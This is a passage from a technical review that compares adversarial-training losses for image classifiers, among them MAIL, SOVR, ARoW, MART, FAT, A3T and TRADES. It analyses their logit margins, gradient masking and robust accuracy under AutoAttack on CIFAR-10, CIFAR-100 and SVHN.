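| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% | 53.40% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% | 53.90% |

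MAIL-AT leads ordinary adversarial training by 6.3 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack, and by 1.4 points on the WideResNet. MAIL-MART also loses its advantage under AutoAttack, with 47.20% accuracy on the ResNet-18 compared with 48.40% for plain MART.

Only MAIL-TRADES keeps a gain under AutoAttack. It leads TRADES by 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the WideResNet, but loses more than two points of clean accuracy on each network. On SVHN, it gains 3.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.0 points of clean accuracy. It shows no gain on CIFAR-100.

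All three variants measure vulnerability in the same way, so the measure alone can't explain why only MAIL-TRADES works. Its mild weights and unweighted clean term are more likely reasons, although MAIL-MART has equally mild weights and still did worse than MART.

One of the paper's own tests also weakens the objection that step counts are too coarse. Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in MAIL-TRADES with a step function that gives vulnerable images a weight of 0.8 and safe ones 0.2. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 0.3 points, to 50.30%, so the continuous weight's finer gradations contributed little.

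When Kanai and colleagues trained MAIL themselves, its deficit was much larger. Under AutoAttack, MAIL scored 39.6% on a PreActResNet-18, compared with 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training, and 43.3% on a WideResNet-34-10, compared with 51.9%. It was also behind by 7.0 points on CIFAR-100 and by 4.4 on SVHN.

The two sets of results aren't fully comparable. The baseline on the smaller network was three points stronger in the later tests, and Kanai and colleagues report β = 0.5, whereas the original paper has −0.5. The sign difference could be only notation, since they took the loss from the MAIL code, which may define β with the opposite sign. They tested only the weighted cross-entropy version, so their results confirm the failure of MAIL-AT but give no evidence about the gain of MAIL-TRADES.

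### Logit margins in reweighted models

Kanai and colleagues then looked for the cause of these failures in the models' logit margins. In GAIRAT's case, they had found that the weights shrank the margins of easy images without enlarging those of difficult ones. They made the same measurements for other methods, on attacked training images from CIFAR-10 at the end of training. The table lists the average margins next to the robust accuracies on test images:

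| Method | Average logit margin | PGD-100 | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | −0.56 | 51.6% | 56.3% | 37.2% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 52.3% | 56.8% | 48.2% |
| MART | 3.46 | 54.0% | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 3.66 | 52.5% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 50.9% | 57.7% | 49.4% |

EWAT (entropy-weighted adversarial training) multiplies each image's loss by 1 plus a term based on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, so the weighting never reduces the loss below its ordinary level. EWAT avoids the large drops in accuracy that MAIL and GAIRAT suffer under AutoAttack.

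To explain why small margins matter, Kanai and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant $L_k$, the fastest rate at which the score of class $k$ can change as the image changes. Within the perturbation limit, an attacker can lower the true class's score by at most $L_y\varepsilon$ and raise a wrong class's score by at most $L_k\varepsilon$. The prediction is therefore safe if

$$m(x)\ge\big(\max_k L_k+L_y\big)\,\varepsilon$$

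where $m(x)$ is the logit margin of the unaltered image. If no score can change by more than 50 per unit of pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack of 8/255 can move each score by at most 1.57. Any image with a margin of at least 3.14 is then safe. Kanai and colleagues call images that fail the condition "potentially misclassified," since the condition doesn't establish that an attack on them exists.

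Finding the true constants requires too much computation, so they used the size of each score's gradient at the image instead. This can underestimate the constant, so their counts of images at risk are estimates and don't prove anything about any single image.

Average margin alone doesn't determine which method is more robust either. EWAT has a much smaller average margin than ordinary adversarial training but similar robust accuracy. On SVHN its average margin is 9.32 and SOVR's is 7.59, but SOVR is more robust under AutoAttack. As in the linear example for MMA training, margins can be larger just because the scores are larger.

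GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients with respect to the image, and Kanai and colleagues attribute their high accuracy under PGD to this. Small gradients alone shouldn't stop PGD, but the largest gradient of any single class's score was bigger in these two models than under ordinary adversarial training. Together, the two measurements suggest that the attack directions for different wrong classes partly cancel, which fits the earlier explanation of why PGD takes a poor direction against GAIRAT.

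The SPSA results also suggest gradient masking. SPSA lowers accuracy 14.6 points more than PGD does for GAIRAT, and 5.9 points more for MAIL. For ordinary adversarial training, SPSA lowers accuracy 4.3 points less than PGD. For MART, the two attacks lower accuracy by almost the same amount, which is consistent with the narrow gap in the AWP results.

### The one-vs-the-rest loss

If weighting cross-entropy mainly shrinks the margins of easy images, one remedy is to leave those images alone and give the difficult ones a loss that enlarges margins faster. This is the idea behind switching one-vs-the-rest (SOVR). Its alternative loss treats a $K$-class problem as $K$ separate yes-or-no questions:

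$$\ell_{\text{OVR}}=\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

The first term is small when the true class's score is high, and each of the other terms is small when the score of its wrong class is strongly negative.

For scores of (3, 1, 0) with the first class true, cross-entropy is 0.17 and the one-vs-the-rest loss is 2.06. One step of gradient descent would push the scores with these strengths:

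| Loss | True class | Leading wrong class | Other wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.156 | −0.114 | −0.042 |
| One-vs-the-rest | +0.047 | −0.731 | −0.500 |

Under cross-entropy, the gradients on the wrong-class logits always sum in magnitude to the gradient on the true-class logit, so they all shrink once the model is confident. The one-vs-the-rest loss lowers each wrong-class logit separately, without this constraint. In this example, the logit margin would grow at a rate of 0.778 instead of 0.270.

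Part of that pressure does not improve the prediction. Subtracting 2 from every score lowers the one-vs-the-rest loss from 2.06 to 0.75, but cross-entropy, the margin and the predicted class stay the same.

Kanai and colleagues rejected the more obvious choice of using the negative logit margin as the loss, because it depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class, and another class's score may change faster under attack. It also lacks a consistency property that both cross-entropy and the one-vs-the-rest loss have, which is that minimizing the loss with unlimited data should lead to the best possible classifier.

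SOVR decides which loss to use as follows:

1. Alter each image in the batch with PGD on ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Compute the logit margin of each altered image.
3. Apply the one-vs-the-rest loss, multiplied by λ, to the $M$ percent of images with the smallest margins.
4. Apply ordinary cross-entropy at full weight to the rest.

For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, $M$ was 40 and λ was 0.4, so about 51 of the 128 images in each batch received the alternative loss. The attack is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, and the extra computation is negligible. The rule is relative, so it selects the same share of images however vulnerable the batch is as a whole.

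Using the one-vs-the-rest loss on every image gave larger margins but lower robust accuracy than SOVR. As $M$ rose, the gap between training and test robust accuracy widened, and AutoAttack accuracy peaked at $M=40$.

### The theorem on margin growth

Kanai and colleagues prove that the one-vs-the-rest loss eventually produces logit margins twice as large as those from cross-entropy, but they prove it for a much simpler problem than adversarial training. The logits of a single image start at zero and move directly down the gradient of the loss in continuous time. The problem includes no network, no attack and no other images sharing the same parameters.

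Let $m$ be the logit margin, $t$ the training time and $w$ a constant weight on the loss. The theorem's formulas are equivalent to

$$\text{one-vs-the-rest:}\quad \tfrac{m}{2}+e^{m/2}=wt+1$$

$$\text{cross-entropy:}\quad (K-1)\,m+e^{m}=Kwt+1$$

When $t$ is large, the exponential terms dominate, so $m$ is close to $2\log(wt)$ for one-vs-the-rest and $\log(Kwt)$ for cross-entropy. The ratio of the first to the second therefore approaches 2 for any fixed weights and number of classes.

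The ratio approaches 2 very slowly, however. With ten classes and $w=1$, the margins are 9.1 and 6.8 at $t=100$, a ratio of 1.3. At $t=10{,}000$ they are 18.4 and 11.5, a ratio of 1.6. Cross-entropy has the slightly larger margin until both margins reach about 3.7.

Kanai and colleagues measured the ratio in real adversarial training by applying each loss to all images. The ratio was 1.87 on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, 1.78 with the larger one, 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100, and they concluded that the simple problem describes training well. But for ten classes with equal weights, the simple problem predicts a ratio of 1.87 only when the one-vs-the-rest margin is around 66, and the average margins in their CIFAR-10 models were below 10. The one-vs-the-rest loss clearly enlarges margins in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain the size of the effect.

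The cross-entropy formula is more useful for understanding reweighting. Multiplying an image's weight by a constant adds only the logarithm of that constant to its long-run margin. In the earlier GAIRAT example, one image had twice its equal share of the weight, which changes its margin by +0.7 according to the formula. Another had 0.00009 times its share, which changes its margin by −9.3. Weights of this kind can shrink the margins of easy images far more than they can enlarge those of difficult ones, which matches the measurements.

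### SOVR's results

These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three training runs. TSOVR combines SOVR with TRADES by applying SOVR to the clean images and keeping the KL term.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | SOVR | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 48.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 52.9% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
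| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 23.7% | 23.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 45.6% | 49.4% | 48.5% | 49.9% |

SOVR remains more robust than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack on all three datasets, and Kanai and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. SOVR is less robust than TRADES on SVHN. On the WideResNet, the two are about equally robust, and SOVR's clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher.

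SOVR still has an advantage when training is stronger overall. With AWP, it reached 56.0%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary adversarial training and 55.6% for TRADES. With a million generated images, SOVR reached 60.9%, ordinary adversarial training 59.3% and TRADES 60.1%.

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, SOVR was 1.6 points below ordinary adversarial training under PGD-100 but 1.4 points above it under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would not have shown the improvement.

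The comparison may favor SOVR somewhat. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, Kanai and colleagues searched over a grid of values for $M$ and λ, but based the loss settings of GAIRAT and MAIL on the original code. For every method, they chose checkpoints by robust accuracy on the test images. All the SOVR results come from their own training runs, so they are not independent confirmation.

### Deriving ARoW from the boundary error

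Like TRADES, anti-robust weighted regularization (ARoW) splits robust error into natural error and boundary error. Yang and colleagues derived a new upper bound on the boundary error and turned it into a loss.

Let $F(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for an image $x$. Let $z$ be an altered copy within the perturbation limit that changes the prediction, if any such copy exists. The derivation has three steps:

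1. An image adds to the boundary error if the model classifies $x$ correctly but some allowed alteration changes the prediction. In that case $F(z)\neq F(x)$, and since $F(x)=y$, also $F(z)\neq y$. The product $\mathbb{1}[F(x)\neq F(z)]\cdot\mathbb{1}[F(z)\neq y]$ therefore equals 1 for every such image.
2. A class with more than half the probability always wins, so if the model misclassifies $z$, the true class has at most half. Apart from exact ties, $\mathbb{1}[F(z)\neq y]$ is no larger than $\mathbb{1}[p_y(z)<\tfrac12]$.
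3. Adding the natural error gives a bound on the whole robust error:

$$R_{\text{rob}}\le \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}[F(x)\neq y]+\mathbb{E}\Big(\mathbb{1}[F(x)\neq F(z)]\cdot\mathbb{1}[p_y(z)<\tfrac12]\Big)$$

The bound is exact with two classes. With more than two, it can count an image twice if the model misclassifies the clean image and an attack changes the prediction to another wrong class. MART's risk formula can also count such images twice.

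Yang and colleagues then replaced each indicator with a smooth quantity and the ideal copy $z$ with a PGD example $x'$. Cross-entropy with label smoothing replaces the natural error, a KL divergence replaces the change of prediction, and $2(1-p_y(x'))$ replaces the last indicator. The loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{smooth}}(p(x),y)+2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\,\big(1-p_y(x')\big)$$

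With the CIFAR-10 settings, label smoothing trains the model towards a probability of 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each other class.

The derivation motivates the loss, but the loss is not an upper bound on robust error because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the KL divergence can be smaller than the indicator it replaces. They used the KL divergence to stay close to TRADES.

### ARoW compared with MART

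The ARoW and MART losses look alike but differ in two of their three parts:

| Part | MART | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| Label-based term | Boosted cross-entropy on the altered image | Smoothed cross-entropy on the clean image |
| Stability term | $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$ |
| Weight on the stability term | $1-p_y(x)$ | $2(1-p_y(x'))$ |

MART's weight depends on the true class's probability before the attack, and ARoW's on its probability afterwards. The weights differ most for images whose true class has a high probability before the attack and a low one after it. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, MART's weight is 0.1 and ARoW's is 1.6. For a misclassified image where it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and 1.8. MART thus gives the misclassified image eight times the weight of the first image, whereas ARoW weights them almost equally.

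MART's KL term gives little weight to images that the model classifies confidently, even if they are vulnerable to attack. This does less harm in MART than it would in ARoW, because MART's boosted cross-entropy also trains on the altered copies. ARoW uses the altered copies only in its KL term, so that term has to provide all the protection against attacks.

Yang and colleagues trained ARoW and MART on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10. ARoW reached 87.65% clean accuracy and 55.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.17% and 51.84% for MART. The gap in AutoAttack accuracy was 2.0 points on SVHN and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were almost tied under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, at 56.37% and 56.30%, but with the DLR loss MART fell to 51.87% while ARoW stayed at 55.17%. Yang and colleagues conclude that MART has gradient masking.

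The change in weight probably explains little of this gap. The paper also tests a third loss, confidence weighted regularization (CoW), which keeps ARoW's label-based term but multiplies the KL term by $2p_y(x)$. This weight is largest for images that the model classifies confidently, the opposite of MART's emphasis. CoW reached 88.53% clean accuracy and 54.79% under Auto-PGD with DLR, where it was only 0.4 points less robust than ARoW. ARoW and CoW weight images in nearly opposite ways, but both beat MART by about three points under this attack, so the label-based term they share is the more likely cause.

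Theory doesn't settle which weight is better either, because both can be derived from valid bounds. Yang and colleagues derive CoW from a different bound, which as printed is correct only for two classes. Its proof assumes that a correct prediction has a probability above one half, but with ten classes that probability may be only 0.4. Replacing the factor 2 with the number of classes corrects the bound, and the change can be absorbed into λ.

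Yang and colleagues also checked which test images ARoW protects. They grouped the images by the true class's probability under attack in an ordinary adversarially trained model, then counted the images that survived AutoAttack:

| Probability of the true class | MART | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 150 | 148 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 729 | 865 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 962 | 984 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,515 | 3,530 |

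Most of ARoW's gain over MART is in the second group, and ARoW protects no more of the least robust images than MART does. MART's counts add up to 53.56% of the test set, higher than its 51.84% in the main comparison, so the tests may have used different models. ARoW's lead here is only 1.7 points.

### How much of ARoW's gain comes from the weight

TRADES is a better baseline for isolating the effect of the weight, because it has the same KL term as ARoW and also trains on clean images with cross-entropy. TRADES scored 54.31% under AutoAttack on the WideResNet, 0.8 points below ARoW. Label smoothing explains only part of the difference, since ARoW led by 0.5 points when both losses used it and by 0.7 when neither did.

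ARoW achieves a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES. On a ResNet-18, TRADES had 82.41% clean accuracy and 49.63% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Depending on λ, ARoW matched either the robust accuracy, with 85.30% clean accuracy, or the clean accuracy, with 51.33% robust accuracy. ARoW also reduced the differences in accuracy between classes. Its lowest clean accuracy for any CIFAR-10 class was 74.5%, compared with 67.1% for TRADES.

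In all these CIFAR-10 comparisons, Yang and colleagues averaged the network's parameters over the later part of training, a technique called stochastic weight averaging. Without it, ARoW scored 52.95% under AutoAttack on the WideResNet and TRADES scored 53.16%, so ARoW's gain over TRADES disappeared. ARoW still had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (87.60% against 85.48%) and was 2.0 points more robust than MART.

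Yang and colleagues suggest that ARoW benefits more from averaging because its weights make the intermediate models more diverse, but they did not measure diversity. These results, like those for SOVR, come from the group that proposed the method. Neither group compared its loss with the other's.

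## FAT and A3T: weaker attacks on misclassified examples

MART, GAIRAT and ARoW attack misclassified images at full strength and give them extra weight somewhere in the loss. Other researchers think training should use weaker attacks on these images. If the model already classifies a photo of a cat as a dog, a full PGD attack produces a copy that the model classifies as a dog with even more confidence, and training then pushes the model to label that copy a cat. Fitting many such copies may distort the decision boundary and lower accuracy on other images.

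*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which a perturbation within the allowed limit changes what the image really shows. The original label is then wrong, and training on the perturbed image amounts to training on label noise. The method uses a second network to shrink the perturbation pixel by pixel, and clean accuracy clearly fell without that network. However, the method is meant to address changes in the true class, which can also happen to images that the model classifies correctly.

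### How FAT stops the attack

Friendly adversarial training (FAT), which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stops PGD soon after it succeeds. It allows at most $K$ steps, of which up to τ can follow a misclassification:

1. Start from the unaltered image.
2. Check the model's prediction. If it is wrong and no extra steps remain, stop.
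3. If it is wrong and extra steps remain, use one up.
4. Take a PGD step and return to step 2, until the attack has taken $K$ steps.

An image that PGD fools after four steps therefore normally receives 4 + τ steps, and an image that the model misclassifies from the start receives only τ. With τ = 0, the misclassified image stays unchanged, as in MMA training. With τ = 1 and the usual step size of 0.007, no pixel moves more than about a quarter of the way to the perturbation limit.

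Zhang, Xu and colleagues want to avoid what they call cross-over mixture, where altered copies of one class land among the images of another. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of one inner layer. The two classes overlapped heavily after a full 20-step attack, but much less when the attack stopped at the first error. In a separate test, clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose, while robust accuracy stopped improving at a τ of about 2. FAT therefore starts with τ = 0 and raises it during training.

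FAT shortens the attack whenever PGD can fool the model on an image, even if the model classifies that image correctly before the attack. Its results therefore can't show the effect of weakening the attack only on misclassified images.

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the TRADES version of FAT and with plain TRADES, using the official code for each. FAT had higher clean accuracy than plain TRADES (85.1% versus 82.8%) but lower accuracy under PGD-100 (50.5% versus 51.7%). Under the gradient-free Square Attack, FAT's accuracy was half a point higher.

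### FAT with the MART loss

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also combined FAT with MART. They kept the MART loss and replaced its PGD attack with the early-stopped one, raising τ by one at epochs 20, 40, 60 and 80. They compared the result with the released MART model on a WideResNet-34-10, with all attacks at 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 83.62% | 67.38% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
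| FAT for MART, trained at 8/255 | 86.40% | 68.94% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| FAT for MART, trained at 16/255 | 84.39% | 68.52% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

They describe this as an improvement, which is true of clean accuracy. With the same training limit, FAT gains 2.8 points of clean accuracy but loses 0.4 points under PGD-20 and 1.4 under CW. Training at 16/255 gains 0.9 points under PGD-20 but still loses 0.8 under CW. The small PGD gain is weak evidence of robustness because these experiments don't include AutoAttack and PGD tends to overstate this loss's robustness. The score-scaling test that revealed GAIRAT's overstated robustness showed no such problem in FAT, but it did not cover this combination.

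The early-stopped attack also changes the effect of the MART loss. For the first 20 epochs, τ is 0, so the attack leaves misclassified images unaltered and the KL divergence between the two outputs is zero. Only the boosted cross-entropy on the unaltered image remains. The combination therefore removes the KL term for the images on which MART weights it most heavily and Zou and colleagues had found it most useful.

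### A3T's reversed attack

Accuracy Aware Adversarial Training (A3T) goes further and reverses the attack on misclassified images. It first records the model's prediction $\hat y$ for the unaltered image, then attacks that prediction instead of the true label $y$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\hat y\big),\qquad \text{training loss}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta^*),y\big)$$

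For a correctly classified image, $\hat y=y$, so the attack is unchanged. For a misclassified image, the attack pushes it away from the wrongly predicted class $\hat y$, but the training loss still uses the true label $y$.

In a two-class example, a model predicts the true class if $x_1+x_2$ is greater than 1. The image (0.4, 0.5) falls short of this threshold by 0.1, so the model misclassifies it. With ε = 0.2, an ordinary attack moves the image to (0.2, 0.3), which falls short by 0.5. A3T moves it to (0.6, 0.7), which exceeds the threshold by 0.3.

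*A3T* proves that, for a linear two-class model, the A3T copy of a misclassified image is never further from the boundary than the ordinary adversarial copy. The A3T copy can still be further from the boundary than the original image, as in this example, where it also lands on the correct side. The model classifies such a copy correctly, so it may have little to learn from it. With more than two classes, lowering the probability of the predicted class may also raise the probability of another wrong class, so the attack doesn't necessarily lower the loss on the true label.

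*A3T* attributes overfitting, which here mainly means low accuracy on clean test images, to ordinary adversarial copies of misclassified images. These copies lie far on the wrong side of the boundary and have a high loss, so a large network can fit them by changing the boundary locally, which makes it generalize poorly. The paper reports that A3T also suffers from robust overfitting, and concludes that the treatment of misclassified images is not the main cause of this problem.

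### What A3T gains

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 used a WideResNet-34-10 and replaced MART's boosted cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% |
| MART with plain cross-entropy | 84.24% | 56.27% | 52.22% |
| A3T | 88.98% | 54.59% | 52.39% |

A3T's clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher than that of this version of MART. Its robust accuracy is 1.7 points lower at the best checkpoint and about equal at the last checkpoint.

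The gain over ordinary adversarial training is less certain because the baseline's figures match those of the weak baseline in the MART paper. A3T scored 52.07% under AutoAttack, while the stronger baseline in the AWP experiments scored 52.60%. A3T's clean accuracy was about three points higher than that stronger baseline's, but A3T was no more robust.

Two other AutoAttack figures in *A3T* look wrong. It lists 55.69% for a MART model with 83.62% clean accuracy, but Ma and colleagues measured 50.94% for a MART model with the same clean accuracy. Their PGD result, 55.84%, is much closer to the listed figure. The 48.70% listed for Dynamic adversarial training equals the PGD-20 accuracy that Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote for that method. If the lower MART figure is right, A3T is slightly more robust than MART under AutoAttack, instead of 3.6 points less robust.

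A better controlled comparison adds A3T's reversed attack to the components of customized adversarial training, which are label smoothing and a separate perturbation limit for each image. Clean accuracy rose from 86.16% to 87.80%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 55.79% to 55.59%. This again suggests that the reversed attack mainly helps on clean images.

A3T also raised average clean accuracy on six language tasks from 84.4% to 88.4%, and accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 51.9%. One task accounts for 3.2 of the 4.0 points gained in clean accuracy.

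### Atypical images and memorization

If some images are too unusual to teach the model anything general, attacking them may do more harm than good. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-100 in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*. They called a training image atypical if removing it from the training set lowered an ordinarily trained model's probability of classifying it correctly by more than 0.15. About 40% of the training images met this threshold.

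An adversarially trained ResNet-18 learned nearly all the atypical training images and most of their adversarial copies. Its clean accuracy on similar test images rose to about 40%, but its robust accuracy on them stayed near 10% throughout training, so fitting the adversarial copies did almost nothing for its robustness on new images.

The atypical images also made the model worse on typical ones. It reached 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images when trained without them, but 85% and 44% when all of them were included. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. Ordinary training on the same images did not cause this harm, which suggests that the adversarial copies did.

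Their remedy, benign adversarial training, gives less weight to atypical images whose altered copies the model misclassifies. The weight is $e^{-\alpha q}$, where $q$ is the highest wrong-class probability, so an image with $q=0.8$ gets a weight of 0.45 when $\alpha=1$. Boosted cross-entropy does the reverse and penalizes a high $q$. On CIFAR-100, benign adversarial training reached 59.5% clean accuracy and 27.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.8% and 30.4% for MART.

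The study supports the view that some hard images harm training, but atypical images are not the same as misclassified ones. By the end of training, the model classified almost all the atypical images correctly, so neither MART nor A3T would have treated them as misclassified. A rule based on current predictions would identify them only before the model had memorized them.

### Training towards the model's own answer

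Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried a more radical treatment of misclassified examples in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*. They studied certified robustness, the share of test images for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful attack within the limit. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced the label of each misclassified image with the model's prediction. If the model classified a cat as a dog, they trained it to predict "dog" throughout the neighborhood of that image. Verified error, a measure of how often the proof fails, dropped sharply, but clean accuracy also dropped sharply because training no longer corrected the model's mistakes.

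The final method keeps the true label and adds MART's weighted KL term. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised certified robustness from 58.6% to 62.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 77.7%. With equal weights for all images, certified robustness was 60.8%.

This is useful evidence for MART's KL term because a proof can't overstate robustness the way a weak attack can. It also compares a KL term focused on uncertain images with an unweighted one, which the MART experiments don't do. But training for a provable guarantee differs from ordinary adversarial training, so the benefit may not carry over to robustness against PGD or AutoAttack.

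### Attacking only some of the images

Fast adversarial training, which saves time by using one-step FGSM, provides the closest test of whether to attack misclassified images. It is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness to multi-step attacks. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* tracked its five categories of training images through such a collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After the collapse, FGSM turned most misclassified images into copies that the model classified correctly. The paper calls this label flipping and links it to the collapse. But A3T deliberately produces such copies without losing its robustness to PGD, so label flipping may be more a symptom of the collapse than a cause.

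The experiment compared training with attacks on every image, on only the correctly classified images, and on only the misclassified ones. Attacking only the misclassified images was less stable and gave much lower robust accuracy than attacking only the correctly classified ones. The paper takes this as evidence that attacks on misclassified images do harm, but the comparison changes the treatment of both groups at once. Leaving the correctly classified images unattacked could by itself explain the loss of robustness.

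A fairer comparison keeps the attack on correctly classified images and varies only how misclassified images are treated. Attacking the misclassified images too made training less stable but raised robust accuracy, which agrees with MART's subset experiment.

A further test suggests that a few extreme copies cause much of the instability. Discarding the about 500 altered copies, out of 50,000, with a loss above 4.5 raised final accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 1.23% to 43.71%. At a loss of 4.5, the true class has a probability of only about 1%. Discarding all copies with a loss above 3, about 19,000, lowered the best robust accuracy from 43.25% to 33.21%, so hard examples are useful overall, even if the most extreme ones are not. Discarding only copies with a loss below 1 also prevented the collapse in accuracy, so the hardest copies can't be its only cause.

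### Separating the attack from the loss

These methods make different choices about a misclassified image:

| Method | Altered copy | Label in the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMA | None | True |
| MART | Full PGD attack on the true label | True, plus a KL term |
| FAT | PGD attack limited to τ steps | True |
| A3T | PGD attack on the predicted label | True |
| Preliminary certified method | Attack on the predicted label | Predicted |

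Most of the findings are compatible with MART's subset experiment, in which misclassified images had to be attacked but a weak attack was enough. FAT weakens the attack but restores some of its strength as τ rises, and its robust accuracy changes little. The gain in clean accuracy doesn't contradict MART's experiment, for which Zou and colleagues reported only robust accuracy.

A3T is harder to reconcile with MART's result. It never attacks the true label of a misclassified image, yet it shows no drastic fall in robustness. One possible reason is that A3T, like MMA training, switches to the normal attack as soon as the model classifies an image correctly, which MART's experiment did not allow. A3T's larger network may also misclassify fewer training images, so how it handles them would matter less.

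An experiment to settle the dispute would have to vary the attack and the loss independently for misclassified images, while keeping the training on all other images fixed. It could combine five treatments (no alteration, random noise, FGSM, full PGD and A3T's reversed attack) with three losses (cross-entropy, cross-entropy with double weight, and cross-entropy plus a KL term). The random noise would show whether an alteration has to be adversarial to help. Doubling the weight and repeating the runs on correctly classified images close to the boundary would supply the controls missing from MART's experiment.

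Each run would need to report clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at a checkpoint chosen on held-out images. If full PGD lowers clean accuracy under every loss without improving robustness, the results would support the weaker attacks used in FAT and A3T. If FGSM and PGD give similar results but the KL term raises AutoAttack accuracy with either attack, Zou and colleagues are right that the loss matters more. Both could be true, because a weak attack might preserve clean accuracy while the KL term adds robustness.

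## The losses compared under a common training recipe

The released models differ in their training settings as well as their losses, so it is fairer to train a model from scratch with each loss, using the same settings, and test them all with AutoAttack. Several groups have done this for MART, TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. Most needed baselines for their own methods, but they had no obvious stake in how these three ranked.

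### MART and TRADES retrained

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust models. To compare losses, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images. They repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra images. Their final test combined AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks with the MultiTargeted attack. On two public models, its results were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's.

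Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a PreActResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 with the three losses, also for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005. They reported results for the last checkpoint and the one with the best PGD-10 accuracy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 for 120 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0035, the value used in the first MART experiments. They chose the best checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy.

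The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The robust figures come from AutoAttack, except those for Gowal and colleagues, which come from the near-equivalent test. All figures are for the best checkpoint.

| Study and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.85% / 50.80% | 82.74% / 51.91% | 80.51% / 51.93% |
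| The same, with 500,000 extra images | 90.93% / 58.41% | 88.36% / 59.45% | 90.45% / 58.25% |
| Tack and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | 83.43% / 47.63% | 82.13% / 49.32% | 77.00% / 46.74% |
| Tack and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.55% / 51.24% | 84.30% / 53.02% | 83.98% / 50.62% |
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 84.28% / 46.33% | 82.39% / 48.04% | 81.91% / 47.45% |

TRADES is more robust than ordinary adversarial training in all five rows, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Every figure in the table includes early stopping, which Rice and colleagues had found removed this advantage. The lead is small but probably not due to chance. When Gowal and colleagues trained the ordinary baseline ten times, its robust accuracy varied by only about 0.23 points. They reported the average of those ten runs, but for other settings they trained two models and kept the one that did better on the held-out images.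 This gives TRADES and MART a slight advantage, but less than a full point.

MART does not consistently outperform ordinary adversarial training. Its robust accuracy ranges from 0.9 points lower to 1.1 points higher. It ties with TRADES in the first row and trails it by 0.6 to 2.6 points in the other rows.

The lack of a cross-entropy term on clean images can't fully explain why MART had lower clean accuracy than RST in the original experiments with extra images. Ordinary adversarial training also lacks this term, yet it has the highest clean accuracy in every row. With extra images, MART also has higher clean accuracy than TRADES. The training settings probably matter too.

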